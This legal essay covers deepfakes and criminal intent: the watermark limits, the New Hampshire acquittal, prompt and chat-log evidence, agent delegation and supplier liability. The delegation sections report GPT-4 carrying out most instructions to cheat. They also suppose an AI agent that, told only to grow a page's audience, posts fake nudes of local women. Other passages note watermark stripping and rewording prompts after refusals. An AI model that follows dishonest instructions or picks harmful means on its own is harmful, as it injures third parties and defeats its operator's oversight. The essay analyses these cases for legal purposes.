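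A watermark is a hidden pattern in the image, so it can survive some of the copying that destroys metadata. Finding one is good evidence that a particular company's model made the picture, but a missing watermark proves very little, because many tools add none and users can remove them. Anyone running the original Stable Diffusion code could switch off its watermark by deleting one line. In 2025 researchers at the University of Waterloo published UnMarker, a program that removed watermarks from AI images more than half the time without knowing how the watermarks worked. Forgers can also copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to discredit it.

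Text is even harder to mark. Masnick, Beadon and colleagues describe the usual method in *deepfakes*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt. A language model picks each word or part of a word partly at random, and the company that runs it tilts those choices very slightly, so that a long passage contains a statistical pattern the company can test for. A scammer's two-line text message is too short to show much of a pattern, and rewriting a longer message weakens the pattern. Masnick and colleagues also expect the burden of marking to fall mainly on people who use AI properly.

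None of these marks normally identifies the user. A company could add a code to each image linking it to the account that made it, but that would also put a tracking mark on every lawful image, and people running open models could leave the code out.

### New Hampshire's first trial

New Hampshire's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes*, section 638:26-a of its criminal code, has since January 2025 made it a felony to knowingly create, distribute or present a deepfake of an identifiable person in order to embarrass, harass, entrap, defame or extort them, or to damage their finances or reputation in some other way. Prosecutors must prove at least one of these harmful aims. The person's consent is not part of the offence. Digital alteration that makes someone appear to say something they never said is enough, even if it doesn't look convincing. Satire and parody are exempt, as are human impersonations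 that don't rely on AI.

The first person charged was Jaxen Cole, a 21-year-old from Gilford who posts motorcycle stunts on social media. A video posted to his Instagram account on 14 February 2025 used police body-camera footage, apparently from an arrest for disobeying an officer. In it, the officer's voice asks why Cole had "taken off" up a hill, then praises his riding, calling him "obviously the best at what you do". The caption asked whether "this cop" would be his valentine, The Laconia Daily Sun reported.

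Prosecutors alleged that Cole had digitally changed the officer's words to embarrass or harass him or damage his reputation. The case looked unusually strong on the points where most investigations fail. The video was on accounts in Cole's name, and the statute covers distributing a deepfake, so prosecutors did not have to prove who had operated the software. The police also had the original footage, which a jury could compare with the post.

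Cole's purpose was more open to argument. The prosecutor, Alexander Smeaton, told the newspaper that Cole had set out to humiliate and harass an officer "for likes on social media". Getting likes is not one of the purposes listed in the statute. Someone who wants attention may not care whether the officer suffers, and would then lack the required purpose. But he may also want to humiliate the officer because that attracts attention. The fake words flattered Cole, and an officer who seemed to fawn over a man he was questioning could well be embarrassed.

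Cole's lawyer, Allison Ambrose, said before the trial that the video was satire or parody, which the federal and state constitutions protect, and that legislators had never meant the law to cover it. A defendant can call a video a parody and also deny that it is altered, though the two arguments are in tension, because the state has to prove every element. Cole rejected a plea offer, according to The Laconia Daily Sun.

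In September 2026 the jury found Cole not guilty on both counts (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*). *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) connects the verdict with the growing difficulty of proving that content is AI-generated. That may be right, but the jurors could also have thought that Cole only wanted attention, or accepted the parody defence, and the verdict doesn't show which explanation is right. Both sides' public arguments before the trial were mostly about purpose and parody.

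The verdict is harder to interpret than Steven Kramer's acquittal over the Biden robocalls. Ramer reported that Kramer admitted ordering the calls, so doubt about who was behind them or whether they were fake can't explain his acquittal.

### Real evidence that suspects call fake

As people learn about deepfakes, it also becomes easier for guilty people to dismiss real recordings as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend". At the first trial over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, the defence lawyer suggested that video evidence against his client might be a deepfake, but the jury convicted. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, the company's lawyers would not confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk were genuine, arguing that he was a likely target for deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and ordered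 Musk to answer questions about the recordings.

To admit a recording, American courts require only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and the jurors then decide whether it is. In 2025 a federal rules committee held in reserve a draft rule under which a party who calls an item a deepfake would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. Only then would the other side have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. That order makes sense, because otherwise any defendant could make the prosecution pay for forensic analysis just by calling a recording fake.

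Police can also mistake a real video for a deepfake. In 2021 officers in Pennsylvania accused a cheerleader's mother of sending a deepfake of one of her daughter's teammates vaping, after an officer judged the video fake by looking at it. Experts who saw the clip thought it was probably real, and prosecutors dropped the claim. A jury still convicted her of harassment over anonymous messages that police had traced to her home. Under a deepfake statute, the officer's mistake could have led to a felony charge for something that never happened.

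Fakes can also frame innocent people. The Maryland principal received threats and had to leave his school while police investigated. In New Hampshire, if a deepfake leads to someone's arrest, its maker commits a separate felony and must pay the arrested person's legal costs, or repay the state if it funded the defence. Prosecutors have to prove one of the harmful purposes behind the deepfake, but not that the maker intended or foresaw the arrest. A man who meant only to embarrass a neighbour would therefore commit the second felony if police arrested the neighbour. That is harsh, but the risk of an arrest is easy to foresee when the fake shows someone committing a crime.

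A synthetic video can affect a case even when nobody believes it is real. In 2026, an Arizona appeals court threw out a sentence over a video in which a dead man appeared to address the court, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. His family had openly used AI to make it.

### What a lower mental element can fix

A lower mental element helps when police have the right person and he admits the act but denies the required intent. The Law Commission found such cases under England's old law. In New Hampshire, a rule requiring only recklessness about harm to the officer's reputation would have weakened any argument that Cole just wanted attention. It would not have removed the parody exemption or the need to prove that the voice was altered.

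Legislators can do more about the other problems. They can remove the need to prove that an image is fake by covering images that appear to show a person, as England did for sharing. They can also cover distribution as well as making, so that prosecutors don't have to prove who ran the software. Even when police know who made a fake, the law may not forbid what that person did. CNBC reported in 2025 that the man who made fakes of the Minnesota women had apparently committed no crime, because he had not distributed them.

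Finding an unknown suspect requires quick access to records. Speeding in Britain needs no proof of intent, but a photograph of a speeding car would be useless without a number plate, and the law also requires the registered keeper to say who was driving. Internet accounts have no equivalent of the number plate or the registered keeper, and creating one would end anonymous speech for everyone. Raising the maximum sentence for the worst English offences to three years would be a smaller step, and it would let investigators use the fast route for obtaining records from American platforms.

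Lowering the mental element while attribution stays weak also risks convicting innocent account holders. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant did the act even under strict liability, but when they have little else to prove, the name on an account or a broadband bill may come to seem like enough. A purpose requirement gives an innocent account holder some protection, because prosecutors have to explain why he would have wanted to harm the victim. Without it, they should need evidence from the device or other proof that he was the person using the account.

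## Proving what the maker meant: prompts, logs and delegated goals

Even after police identify the person who made or shared an image and show that it is fake, prosecutors must still prove what he was thinking at the time. Direct evidence of intent is usually difficult or impossible to find, as a federal appeals court noted in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a case about a trader and his software. American courts therefore let prosecutors prove intent from the circumstances, and jurors may combine pieces of evidence that would each be too weak alone.

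Jurors infer intent from what people ordinarily want when they act a certain way. Someone who uploads a colleague's photo to a nudification tool presumably wants a nude of her, because the tool does little else. But neither American nor English law requires jurors to draw that inference. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. In England, section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967 requires juries to consider all the evidence and does not bind them to find that a defendant intended a result just because it was natural and probable.

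### From an explicit prompt to a bare goal

A person who uses an image generator usually has to write down what he wants, unlike someone who edits a photo by hand. The table ranks six kinds of evidence, strongest first, by how well they prove that a man deliberately made a fake nude of a particular woman. The other columns show how well each kind proves two further points that an offence may require.

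| Evidence | He meant to make it | He knew or suspected she hadn't agreed | He wanted to hurt her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt with her name or photo that asks for a nude | Nearly conclusive | Some | Little |
| More attempts after the tool refused | Strong | Strong, if the refusal mentioned consent | Little |
| Choice of a nudification tool | Strong for a nude, weak for a nude of her | Little | Little |
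| Captions, or messages to her | Indirect | Strong | Strong |
| A vague prompt | Depends on what the tool usually produced | Little | Little |
| A bare goal given to an AI agent | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

An explicit prompt comes close to proving a charge under England's offence of making a fake, which requires no purpose beyond making it. It helps much less under New Hampshire's deepfake law, where prosecutors must prove an aim such as harassing or embarrassing someone, because a harasser and a curious student might type the same words. Occasionally the prompt includes the reason and is strong evidence of that aim, as when a man asks for a background that looks like the woman's office so that her colleagues will believe the picture.

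Trying again after a refusal rules out accident. If a tool replies that it doesn't make sexual images of real people without their permission, and the user rewords the request or tries another tool, they can hardly claim they never thought about consent. But tools also refuse harmless requests, and someone may reasonably try again after a filter blocks a swimwear advertisement. Prosecutors therefore need the text of the refusal as well as the number of attempts.

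A nudification tool has few uses other than making nudes, so choosing one is better evidence that a person meant to make a nude image than choosing a general image generator. The choice doesn't show whose picture the person meant to use, and some people use such tools on pictures of themselves.

Captions and messages are weaker evidence than the tool of who made a picture, because anyone can write a cruel caption on a picture that somebody else made. But they are the best evidence of why a person shared it. Under a law that requires a purpose to harm, a single message such as "wait until your boss sees this" may be stronger evidence than many prompts.

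A vague prompt, such as a request to make a woman's photo "hotter", has to be read together with the user's history. If the tool had returned a nude the last ten times he typed it, he knew what he would get, but on his first attempt he may have expected the tool only to give her a more flattering dress.

An AI agent, software that plans and carries out tasks by itself, needs even less instruction. A man can tell one to double his web page's audience without mentioning a picture or a woman.

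### The first TAKE IT DOWN Act conviction

The first conviction under the Act did not depend on such subtle inferences about intent. James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio). Between December 2024 and June 2025 he sent at least six women harassing messages with real and AI-generated nude images. He made a video that appeared to show one woman having sex with her father and sent it to her co-workers. He also threatened to circulate sexual images of women unless their mothers sent him nude photos of themselves. He left voicemails threatening rape, and some of his threats mentioned the victims' home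 addresses. He also put the faces of local boys into sexual images.

The threats alone were enough to show Strahler's aim, but his lies also showed what he knew. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* describes how the first woman to go to the police had told her friends, including Strahler, about the anonymous messages. He offered to keep his phone on for her at all hours and texted, "My heart hurts seeing this happen to you." He therefore knew that the messages he was sending distressed her and that she had not agreed to any of it.

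Police in Hilliard, a suburb of Columbus, questioned Strahler two days after the woman reported the messages, and he admitted sending them. They charged him with misdemeanours on 5 January 2025, according to A&E Crime + Investigation's *An Ohio Man Was the First to Be Convicted*, and he was soon released under an order not to contact her. About three months later, one of her co-workers began to receive the images, including at least one that Strahler had already admitted sending. Police warned him again. The woman then got calls from numbers disguised as her bosses', Beck writes. A search of his phone led police to other women he had dated and harassed. They arrested him again on 12 June, and federal prosecutors charged him on 23 June. Someone who continues after an arrest, a court order and a warning can't plausibly say that he was joking or that he thought she didn't mind.

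The U.S. Attorney's Office said Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. Beck infers that he probably looked for models made for sexual content, since the leading AI companies offer far fewer. That is a fair inference about what he wanted to make, but it adds little evidence of why, because a collector who never contacted anyone could have tried just as many.

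A judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison on 8 September 2026 (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Most of that must reflect his other crimes, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act's maximum for fakes of adults is two years, and the Act could cover only what he published in the few weeks between 19 May 2025, when it became law, and his arrest that June. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury or appeal court used his case to decide how much a publisher must know about consent, or what counts as intending harm.

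In May 2026 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two men with posting AI-generated pornography of dozens of women, and these cases may be more informative. Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that one of them published at least 240 albums of female politicians, musicians and singers. The albums were allegedly posted on pornography sites, whereas Strahler sent his threats to the women themselves. If the defendants say they wanted only an audience, prosecutors may have to rely on the part of the Act covering images that actually cause harm.

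### How investigators get prompts and logs

The simplest source is the suspect's own phone or computer, which may hold his chat histories as well as the pictures.

The company that runs the tool is the other main source of evidence. American investigators usually obtain a warrant for the content of conversations, while a subpoena can be enough for basic account details. In 2025 Homeland Security investigators had a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user behind some harmless ChatGPT prompts that a suspect had quoted to an undercover agent. Companies don't keep everything, and a user who deletes his history promptly may destroy the record. If he does it just after police have contacted him, a jury may treat the deletion as evidence that he knew he had something to hide.

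People who sue can obtain chat records too. In December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations involving an 18-year-old who had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Owen, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). Victims, their families and the provincial government had sued OpenAI, which fought to keep the logs secret. Such disclosures are becoming more common, according to a Washington Post article summarised in *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (Slashdot, 2026).

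In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled on 17 February 2026 that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for material prepared for litigation covered records of a suspect's conversations with a chatbot (HSF Kramer, *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged*, 2026). Bradley Heppner was under investigation for securities fraud and already had lawyers. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to analyse his legal position. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. The court was aware of no earlier case on the point.

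Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* compares Heppner's chats to a Google search, which doesn't become privileged when a client later shows the results to his lawyer. Rakoff suggested that the answer might differ if a lawyer had directed the use of the tool, because Claude could then resemble an expert working for the lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning also applies to some business versions of these tools. A week before Rakoff's opinion, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected the AI-assisted preparation of a plaintiff who was suing without a lawyer. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* compares the two rulings.

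None of this helps a man whose prompts asked for a fake nude or a cloned voice, because those prompts weren't requests for legal advice. The Fifth Amendment doesn't help him either, because it stops the state from forcing people to testify against themselves, and nobody forced him to type. The *Heppner* ruling matters more for what he types afterwards. If he asks a chatbot whether posting a fake of a colleague can lead to prison, and posts another one the next day, his question is good evidence of what he knew.

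Logs can also be misleading. People use chatbots to write fiction, test the filters out of curiosity and vent anger that they never act on. A researcher who checks whether a tool refuses abusive requests may have a history that looks worse than an abuser's. Jurors need to see what users did with the output to tell these people from abusers.

### "The model added it" and "the likeness was chance"

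A defendant may admit writing the prompt but say that he asked for something innocent and the software made it sexual. Sometimes that will be true, and then he has not committed England's making offence. But if he enters the same prompt again, knowing what it produced last time, a jury may find that he intended the result. If he posts the picture, it hardly matters how it was made, because he decided to share it after seeing it.

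In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ayres and Balkin apply similar reasoning to text. A person who publishes a chatbot's false accusation chose what to ask and chose to publish the answer. If he designed the prompt to produce damaging claims about a public figure, true or not, Ayres and Balkin would treat him as having "actual malice", the mental element that *Sullivan* requires. That fits the existing standard well, since asking for accusations without caring whether they are true is reckless disregard for the truth.

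The other defence is that the image shows nobody in particular, and any resemblance to a real woman is a coincidence. Image models do sometimes produce a face that looks like someone's. If that happened, the maker didn't intend an image of her, and the English offence requires that he meant to show another person. But the evidence usually defeats this claim. It fails immediately if he put her name in the prompt, uploaded her photo or trained a model on her pictures. An image that reproduces her tattoo and the curtains in her holiday photo as well as her face can't be a chance resemblance.

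Captions can also defeat the defence that an image shows no real person. One of the men charged in Brooklyn, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly advertised his images as showing real people he knew, and one album seems to have started from graduation pictures in a school yearbook, Beck reports. A man who has told his audience that the woman is real will have trouble convincing a jury that he invented her. Even a maker who truly believed he had invented her loses the defence if he posts the image again after a woman who resembles it contacts him to object, because he then knows that it looks like a real person who objects.

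### Intent in the design of a program

Michael Coscia's case is the best American precedent for inferring a person's intent from their instructions to a machine. In 2011 he traded futures, contracts to buy or sell something at a set price later, using software he had commissioned. When he wanted to buy cheaply, the program placed a small order to buy below the market price and then much larger orders to sell. The large orders made it look as though many traders wanted to sell, so the price fell and his small order went through. The program then cancelled the large orders and did the reverse to sell at a higher price. The process took about two-thirds of a second, and he repeated it tens of thousands of times, making $1.4 million.

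Congress had made it a crime to place an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepted it, a practice called spoofing. Coscia said that his orders were real and that anyone could have traded on them. The evidence against him came mostly from the software:

- The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to work "like a decoy" and to pump the market.
- The program cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or if someone accepted part of one, or once the small order had gone through.
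- On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones.
- Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders.

When officials asked why the program protected the large orders from being accepted but not the small ones, Coscia answered, "That's just how it was programmed." The jury convicted him, and the appeals court upheld the conviction and three-year sentence. His lawyers had pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The judges replied that lawful traders cancel because something happens after they place an order, whereas Coscia intended from the start to cancel.

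The same reasoning would apply to a man who writes a script that collects women's profile photos, sends them to a nudification tool and emails the results to their employers. Emailing the employers would show a purpose to harm more clearly than any of the pictures, and it would be no defence that the computer sent the emails.

But the *Coscia* evidence depended on a person having chosen each rule. Suppose Coscia had instead told a learning system to maximise profit, and it had discovered spoofing on its own. There would have been no cancellation rule to show the jury and no programmer to testify about what he had asked for. The same trading pattern would have been evidence of what the software had learned to do. Prosecutors would have needed to show that Coscia understood the pattern and kept the system running.

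### Cheating without saying so

People may behave differently when they can give a machine a goal without stating the dishonest part. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments with a total of more than 8,000 participants, reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the basic task, a participant privately saw ten rolls of a die and reported each one, earning a cent for every point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

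In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Those who used a machine instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as what to report after rolling a one. Some chose a set of example reports to train it on, which could be honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The rest set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

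| How the rolls were reported | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a machine following the participant's explicit rules | About 75% |
| By a machine trained on examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| By a machine given only a goal on the dial | About 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to use the machine, produced almost the same figures. The researchers think cheating lowers people's opinion of themselves, but by less when they don't have to spell out the lie.

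These results pose a problem for a law that requires purpose. Someone who turned the dial to profit could truthfully say that he never told the machine to lie. Prosecutors could prove only that he wanted more money, as did everyone in the experiment, including the honest participants.

A knowledge or recklessness standard would work better, because people often understand what a vague instruction will lead to. Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group to predict what a machine trained on each set of examples would do, and the most common predictions were right. A person who picks the all-sixes examples can therefore hardly deny having seen the risk of false reports.

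The 15% figure should not be applied directly to chatbots and image generators, though, because their users normally write instructions in words. When 390 other participants had to write instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules. The researchers found no evidence in the die task that people asked more of a machine than of a human helper. Written requests also leave a record. One example in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, includes the words "please cheat for the maximum", which a prosecutor could quote in court. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

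Participants also did not seek out vague instructions as a way to cheat. About half used the machine whichever way they could instruct it, though the researchers had expected more to use it when they could instruct it vaguely. People seem to take advantage of vagueness when the software allows it, so the software's design matters. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of how the machine will interpret an instruction.

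The models followed instructions to cheat more often than people did. When told to cheat fully in the die task, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and human helpers 42%, although the helpers lost money by refusing. In a tax game, where cheating reduced a donation to the Red Cross, the figures were 61% and 26%. GPT-4 dates from 2023. Three models from 2024 also carried out most such instructions, though today's models may refuse more or less often. There is a fair chance that a human helper hired to cheat will refuse, and the helper could later testify, but software may do neither.

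Because the stakes were a few cents and nobody risked punishment, the experiments are better evidence of how people excuse themselves than of what fraudsters do. Someone who wants to ruin a former partner is unlikely to limit their instructions to a dial setting.

### When an agent chooses the unlawful means

Suppose a man who runs a local gossip page gives an AI agent access to it and tells the agent to double the page's followers in a month. The agent generates realistic nudes of women in the town and posts them. The man never asked for the images and didn't know about them.

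Criminal law has an old rule for people who commit crimes through others who aren't to blame. An adult who sends a small child into a shop to steal is treated as the thief, and lawyers call the child an innocent agent. Section 2.06 of the *Model Penal Code* includes a version of this rule, which extends easily to software, since using a machine to commit a crime is no different from using a tool. But the rule attributes only the act to the user, who must already have had the mental state that the offence requires. It therefore wouldn't help prove intent against the man with the gossip page, who wanted followers.

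A recklessness standard for consent doesn't solve this problem, because the sharing itself must still be intentional. Australia's offence covers a sender who is reckless about consent, and England's covers one who doesn't reasonably believe the person shown consents, but both require that he meant to share something. Neither covers a user whose software published an image he didn't intend to share. Convicting him would require an offence of recklessly allowing software to publish such images.

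A campaign volunteer who tells an AI agent to help his candidate win plainly means to influence the election, which is the further purpose that Minnesota's election deepfake law requires. But if the agent then posts a deepfake of the opponent, the volunteer is not aware of the fake. A marketer who tells an agent to sell as much as possible is closer to guilt, since American courts accept reckless indifference to the truth in fraud cases. If he knows that the agent invents customer reviews and leaves it running, a jury could find that he intended to deceive buyers.

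Foreseeability alone rarely makes someone guilty of a serious crime. The American rule that holds conspirators liable for each other's foreseeable crimes is an exception, but conspiracy requires an agreement between people, and software can't be a party to one. The UK Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that foreseeing an accomplice's crime is evidence of an intention to help with it but doesn't replace that intention.

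If the man sees the agent's first post and leaves the agent running, he knows that more are likely. If he suspects what it is doing and switches off its activity reports to avoid finding out, a court may treat him as wilfully blind. Agents that ask for permission before they post also produce evidence. A user who read a post and then approved it intended to publish it, and one who approves every request without looking has at least taken a risk.

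Civil law covers more cases because it can make people pay for carelessness. The woman could argue that a reasonable person would not have given an unsupervised agent both an image generator and a public account. The defendant would answer that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that courts should not accept this defence merely because the path to the harm was novel or obscure. Otherwise, the makers of the least understandable systems would have the best defence.

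### Objective standards for people who use AI

Ayres and Balkin would apply this approach across the law. They argue that software lacks human intentions, so the law should judge its use by the objective standard of what a reasonable person would have done. Courts should presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law would require proof of purpose, knowledge or recklessness against a human who acted directly, it should require the people who design or use the program to take reasonable care. In their view, replacing a human employee with a machine should not reduce anyone's legal duty.

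They answer the free-speech argument in *Counterman*, where the Supreme Court required recklessness for threats so that fear of prosecution would not silence lawful speakers. They argue that a program has no such fear and no liberty for the law to protect. They add that listeners' interests don't change the result, since the law doesn't excuse a malicious lie just because somebody wanted to hear it.

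But a person, not the program, pays the damages, and he may well become more cautious about what he publishes with AI. That is the self-censorship that worried the Court. Ayres and Balkin accept that ordinary defamation rules apply to a human who publishes a chatbot's output, but they also say he should not share what he reasonably should know is false. That is a negligence standard, and *Sullivan* requires more for claims about public figures. Under their standard, a political blogger who used a chatbot for research would have less protection than one who made the same mistake with a newspaper archive.

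They defend the duty to check partly by arguing that chatbots often invent facts. They concede that users may one day reasonably rely on better chatbots, so the standard would become easier to meet as the software improved. Their proposal is much better suited to compensation than to prison sentences. If courts convicted the man with the gossip page of an intentional crime because his software did something foreseeable, they would come close to the presumption that the Supreme Court rejected in *Sandstrom*.

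Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They would then assign responsibility to people or companies without making the system a legal person. Jones Walker, a law firm, thinks separating responsibility from legal personhood helps because a court can attribute conduct without first deciding whether software has rights. The approach could help a claimant who sues over a wrong that requires intent. For a criminal conviction, it has the same weakness as Ayres and Balkin's presumption, because the court would be finding intention in the software and not in the defendant.

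### Punishing the AI

Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch considered a more radical answer in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They argued that there may be AI crimes for which no person deserves punishment, because nobody involved was careless enough. Criminal law already convicts companies by treating employees' mental states as the company's. A court could do something similar with an AI system, or look for behaviour that functions like intention, such as repeatedly adjusting its actions until it reaches a harmful result. A conviction would express public condemnation of what happened to the victim.

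They nevertheless concluded that punishing AI would be a poor choice for now, because changes to the law on human beings could do most of the same things better, and punishing AI might encourage people to treat machines as having rights. They preferred modest new offences for people who develop or operate AI irresponsibly, together with wider civil liability.

There is also a practical case against punishing software. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to modern companies, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. Convicting the gossip page's agent would not compensate the women, and deleting it would not stop its owner from starting another.

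*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes reducing the need to find a guilty mind by designing agents to obey the law. If an agent refused to publish fake nudes, there would be no publication to prosecute. But a person who wants an unlawful result can use an agent without that design, and a person whose agent breaks the law despite it can claim more plausibly that he didn't foresee the harm.

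### California's ban on blaming the AI

California took a narrower step with AB 316, a 2025 law that has applied since January 2026. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI can't argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The owner of the gossip page, for example, could not tell a civil court that the agent alone was responsible.

There is some evidence that the argument would otherwise work. In an experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants could raise or cut the pay of a person who had either done a task for them or delegated it. When the result was bad, participants treated people who had delegated to a machine better than people who had done the task themselves, but they gave no such advantage to people who had delegated to a human. Jurors hear evidence and legal instructions that these participants did not, so the effect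 on a real verdict could be smaller.

The law applies only to civil cases, so a defendant in a criminal trial can still argue that the software acted on its own. It also leaves other defences in place, including arguments about what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it. A civil defendant who can't blame the AI may therefore use much the same evidence to argue that they could not have known what it would do. The law doesn't establish the defendant's state of mind either, so a woman who sued the owner of the gossip page for an intentional wrong would still have to prove his intention.

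The ban also treats a casual user and the company that built the system alike, although only the company could have tested it thoroughly. Courts can correct for that when deciding what care was reasonable, because a person who followed a popular product's instructions has usually taken more care than a company that ignored its own test results.

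## Liability of those who supply the tools

The company that runs an AI image tool can test it before release, see what people ask for, and change what it produces for every user at once. Legislators have therefore begun to hold suppliers responsible for the fake nudes their customers make. A supplier doesn't choose any particular picture and usually doesn't know who the woman in it is, so legislators have had to decide how much fault, if any, to require before a supplier is liable.

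### Why lawmakers turn to suppliers

Jessica Guistolise, one of the Minnesota women whose friend made pornographic fakes of them, told legislators that he had done the same to more than 80 others, apparently without committing a crime. Even if he had broken the law, prosecuting him would have dealt with only one man, and only afterwards, while a tool that blocked such requests would have hindered him and everyone else who tried the same.

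Suppliers are also easier to pursue than users because there are far fewer of them. The Minnesota Attorney General, in the brief defending the state's ban on nudification tools, cites figures that the anti-violence group RAINN gave legislators. More than 24 million people used such tools in a single month, and 16 websites drew 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Police could investigate only a small fraction of those users, but a government can sue the operators of 16 websites. San Francisco's city attorney did so in August 2024, and about ten of the sites later shut down or became unavailable in California.

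Some suppliers also have the money to pay damages. SpaceX, which owns Grok's maker xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in lawsuits, according to the state's brief. The claims include a class action by five children in California and suits by two Arkansas families, who say Grok users made sexual images of them or their daughters.

xAI is an unusually convenient defendant, though. The people behind a small undress app may hide their names and live abroad, and a volunteer who releases a free image model may have no money and no record of who downloaded it. Minnesota lets its residents sue in its courts wherever the tool's owner is, but a judgment against an anonymous operator overseas is worth very little.

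### From encouraging misuse to missing safeguards

Courts most readily hold a supplier liable when it encourages misuse. *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned companies that gave away file-sharing software, which people mostly used to copy music and films illegally. The U.S. Supreme Court held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting its unlawful use is liable for the unlawful use that results. The Court's evidence of that aim included the companies' efforts to attract former users of Napster, a music-sharing service that had lost in court for helping people infringe copyright. The companies had also not tried to build a filter, and their advertising revenue rose with use of the software. An app that advertises with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want", which RAINN quoted to the Minnesota legislature, would have trouble avoiding liability under a similar test.

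A supplier that knows about misuse but does not encourage it is usually not liable. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued three social media companies, which knew that the group's supporters used their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated those supporters like any other users and had not consciously taken part in the attack. The operator of an image tool is in a similar position if it knows only that some users make fake nudes, but it is more likely to be liable if it knows that one account has made dozens and continues to serve that account.

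A notice about a particular image removes doubt about what a company knows. Since 19 May 2026 the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required websites and apps that mainly host their users' posts to run a system for removal requests. The person shown, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that the person did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The duty covers real images as well as fakes. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it and does not have to prove that a moderator read the request or agreed with it.

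A platform risks a penalty if it ignores a valid request but has immunity if it takes down a lawful picture in good faith, and Congress set no specific penalty for false requests. A cautious company will therefore remove almost anything that someone complains about. Before Congress passed the bill, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, objected that the bill lacked safeguards against bad-faith requests.

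The UK has also adopted a 48-hour duty. It covers copies of the same image as well as the original post, according to UKTN (2026), and the government may create a secure list of abusive images so that platforms can recognise them instantly.

A removal duty helps only after someone has made and posted the image and the victim has found it. It also does nothing about an app that sends the finished image to its user and hosts no posts.

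Legislators who want to act earlier can require reasonable safeguards. A court would ask whether the company did what a careful company would do, such as testing its filters, checking finished pictures for nudity and closing the accounts of users who keep trying to make such pictures. This is a negligence standard, and it resembles the UK offence of failing to prevent fraud, where a company has a defence if it proves it had reasonable procedures. If a user gets past a good filter by rewording a request, the company is not at fault, but under strict liability it would still be liable.

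### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota chose strict liability. Governor Tim Walz signed HF 1606 in May 2026 after 197 legislators had voted for it and one against. The law professor Jeff Kosseff told MPR News (2026) that the law is unusual because it goes after the technology provider. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* contains these rules, which took effect on 1 August:

- Anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not let a user nudify an image with it, or nudify one for a user.
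- To "nudify" is to alter or generate a picture so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the part is theirs.
- Nobody may advertise or promote such a service.
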